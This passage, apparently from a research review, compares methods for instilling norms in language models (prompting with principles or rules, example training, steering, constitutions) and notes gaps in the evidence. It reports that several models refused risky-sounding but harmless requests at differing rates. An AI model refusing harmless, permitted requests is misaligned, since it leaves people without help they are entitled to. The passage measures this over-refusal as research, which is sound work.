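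But the two models differed in their underlying model as well as their safety training. One was built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1, which may account for some of the gap. The experiment also varied the form of the prompt, using either eight general principles or about thirty specific rules. Neither was consistently better. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the fewest risky-sounding harmless requests when given principles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused the fewest when given rules.

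### Which implementations the experiments cover

None of these studies tests one norm with all five implementations. Yang and colleagues compared prompting with training on examples, and PsySET compared those two and steering. Maiya and colleagues compared prompting and steering with training on a written constitution. No study included response-filtering classifiers or reinforcement learning with a reward, so there is no direct evidence on how those two compare with the rest for the same norm.

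Among these comparisons, only the safety experiment directly tested whether models held back a behavior when it wasn't wanted. A sarcastic persona, an angry tone or a conversational style should show in every response, so a method can score well by producing as much of the behavior as possible. The reframing norm also requires the model to recognize when a cue would be out of place, as with the user whose partner hit her.
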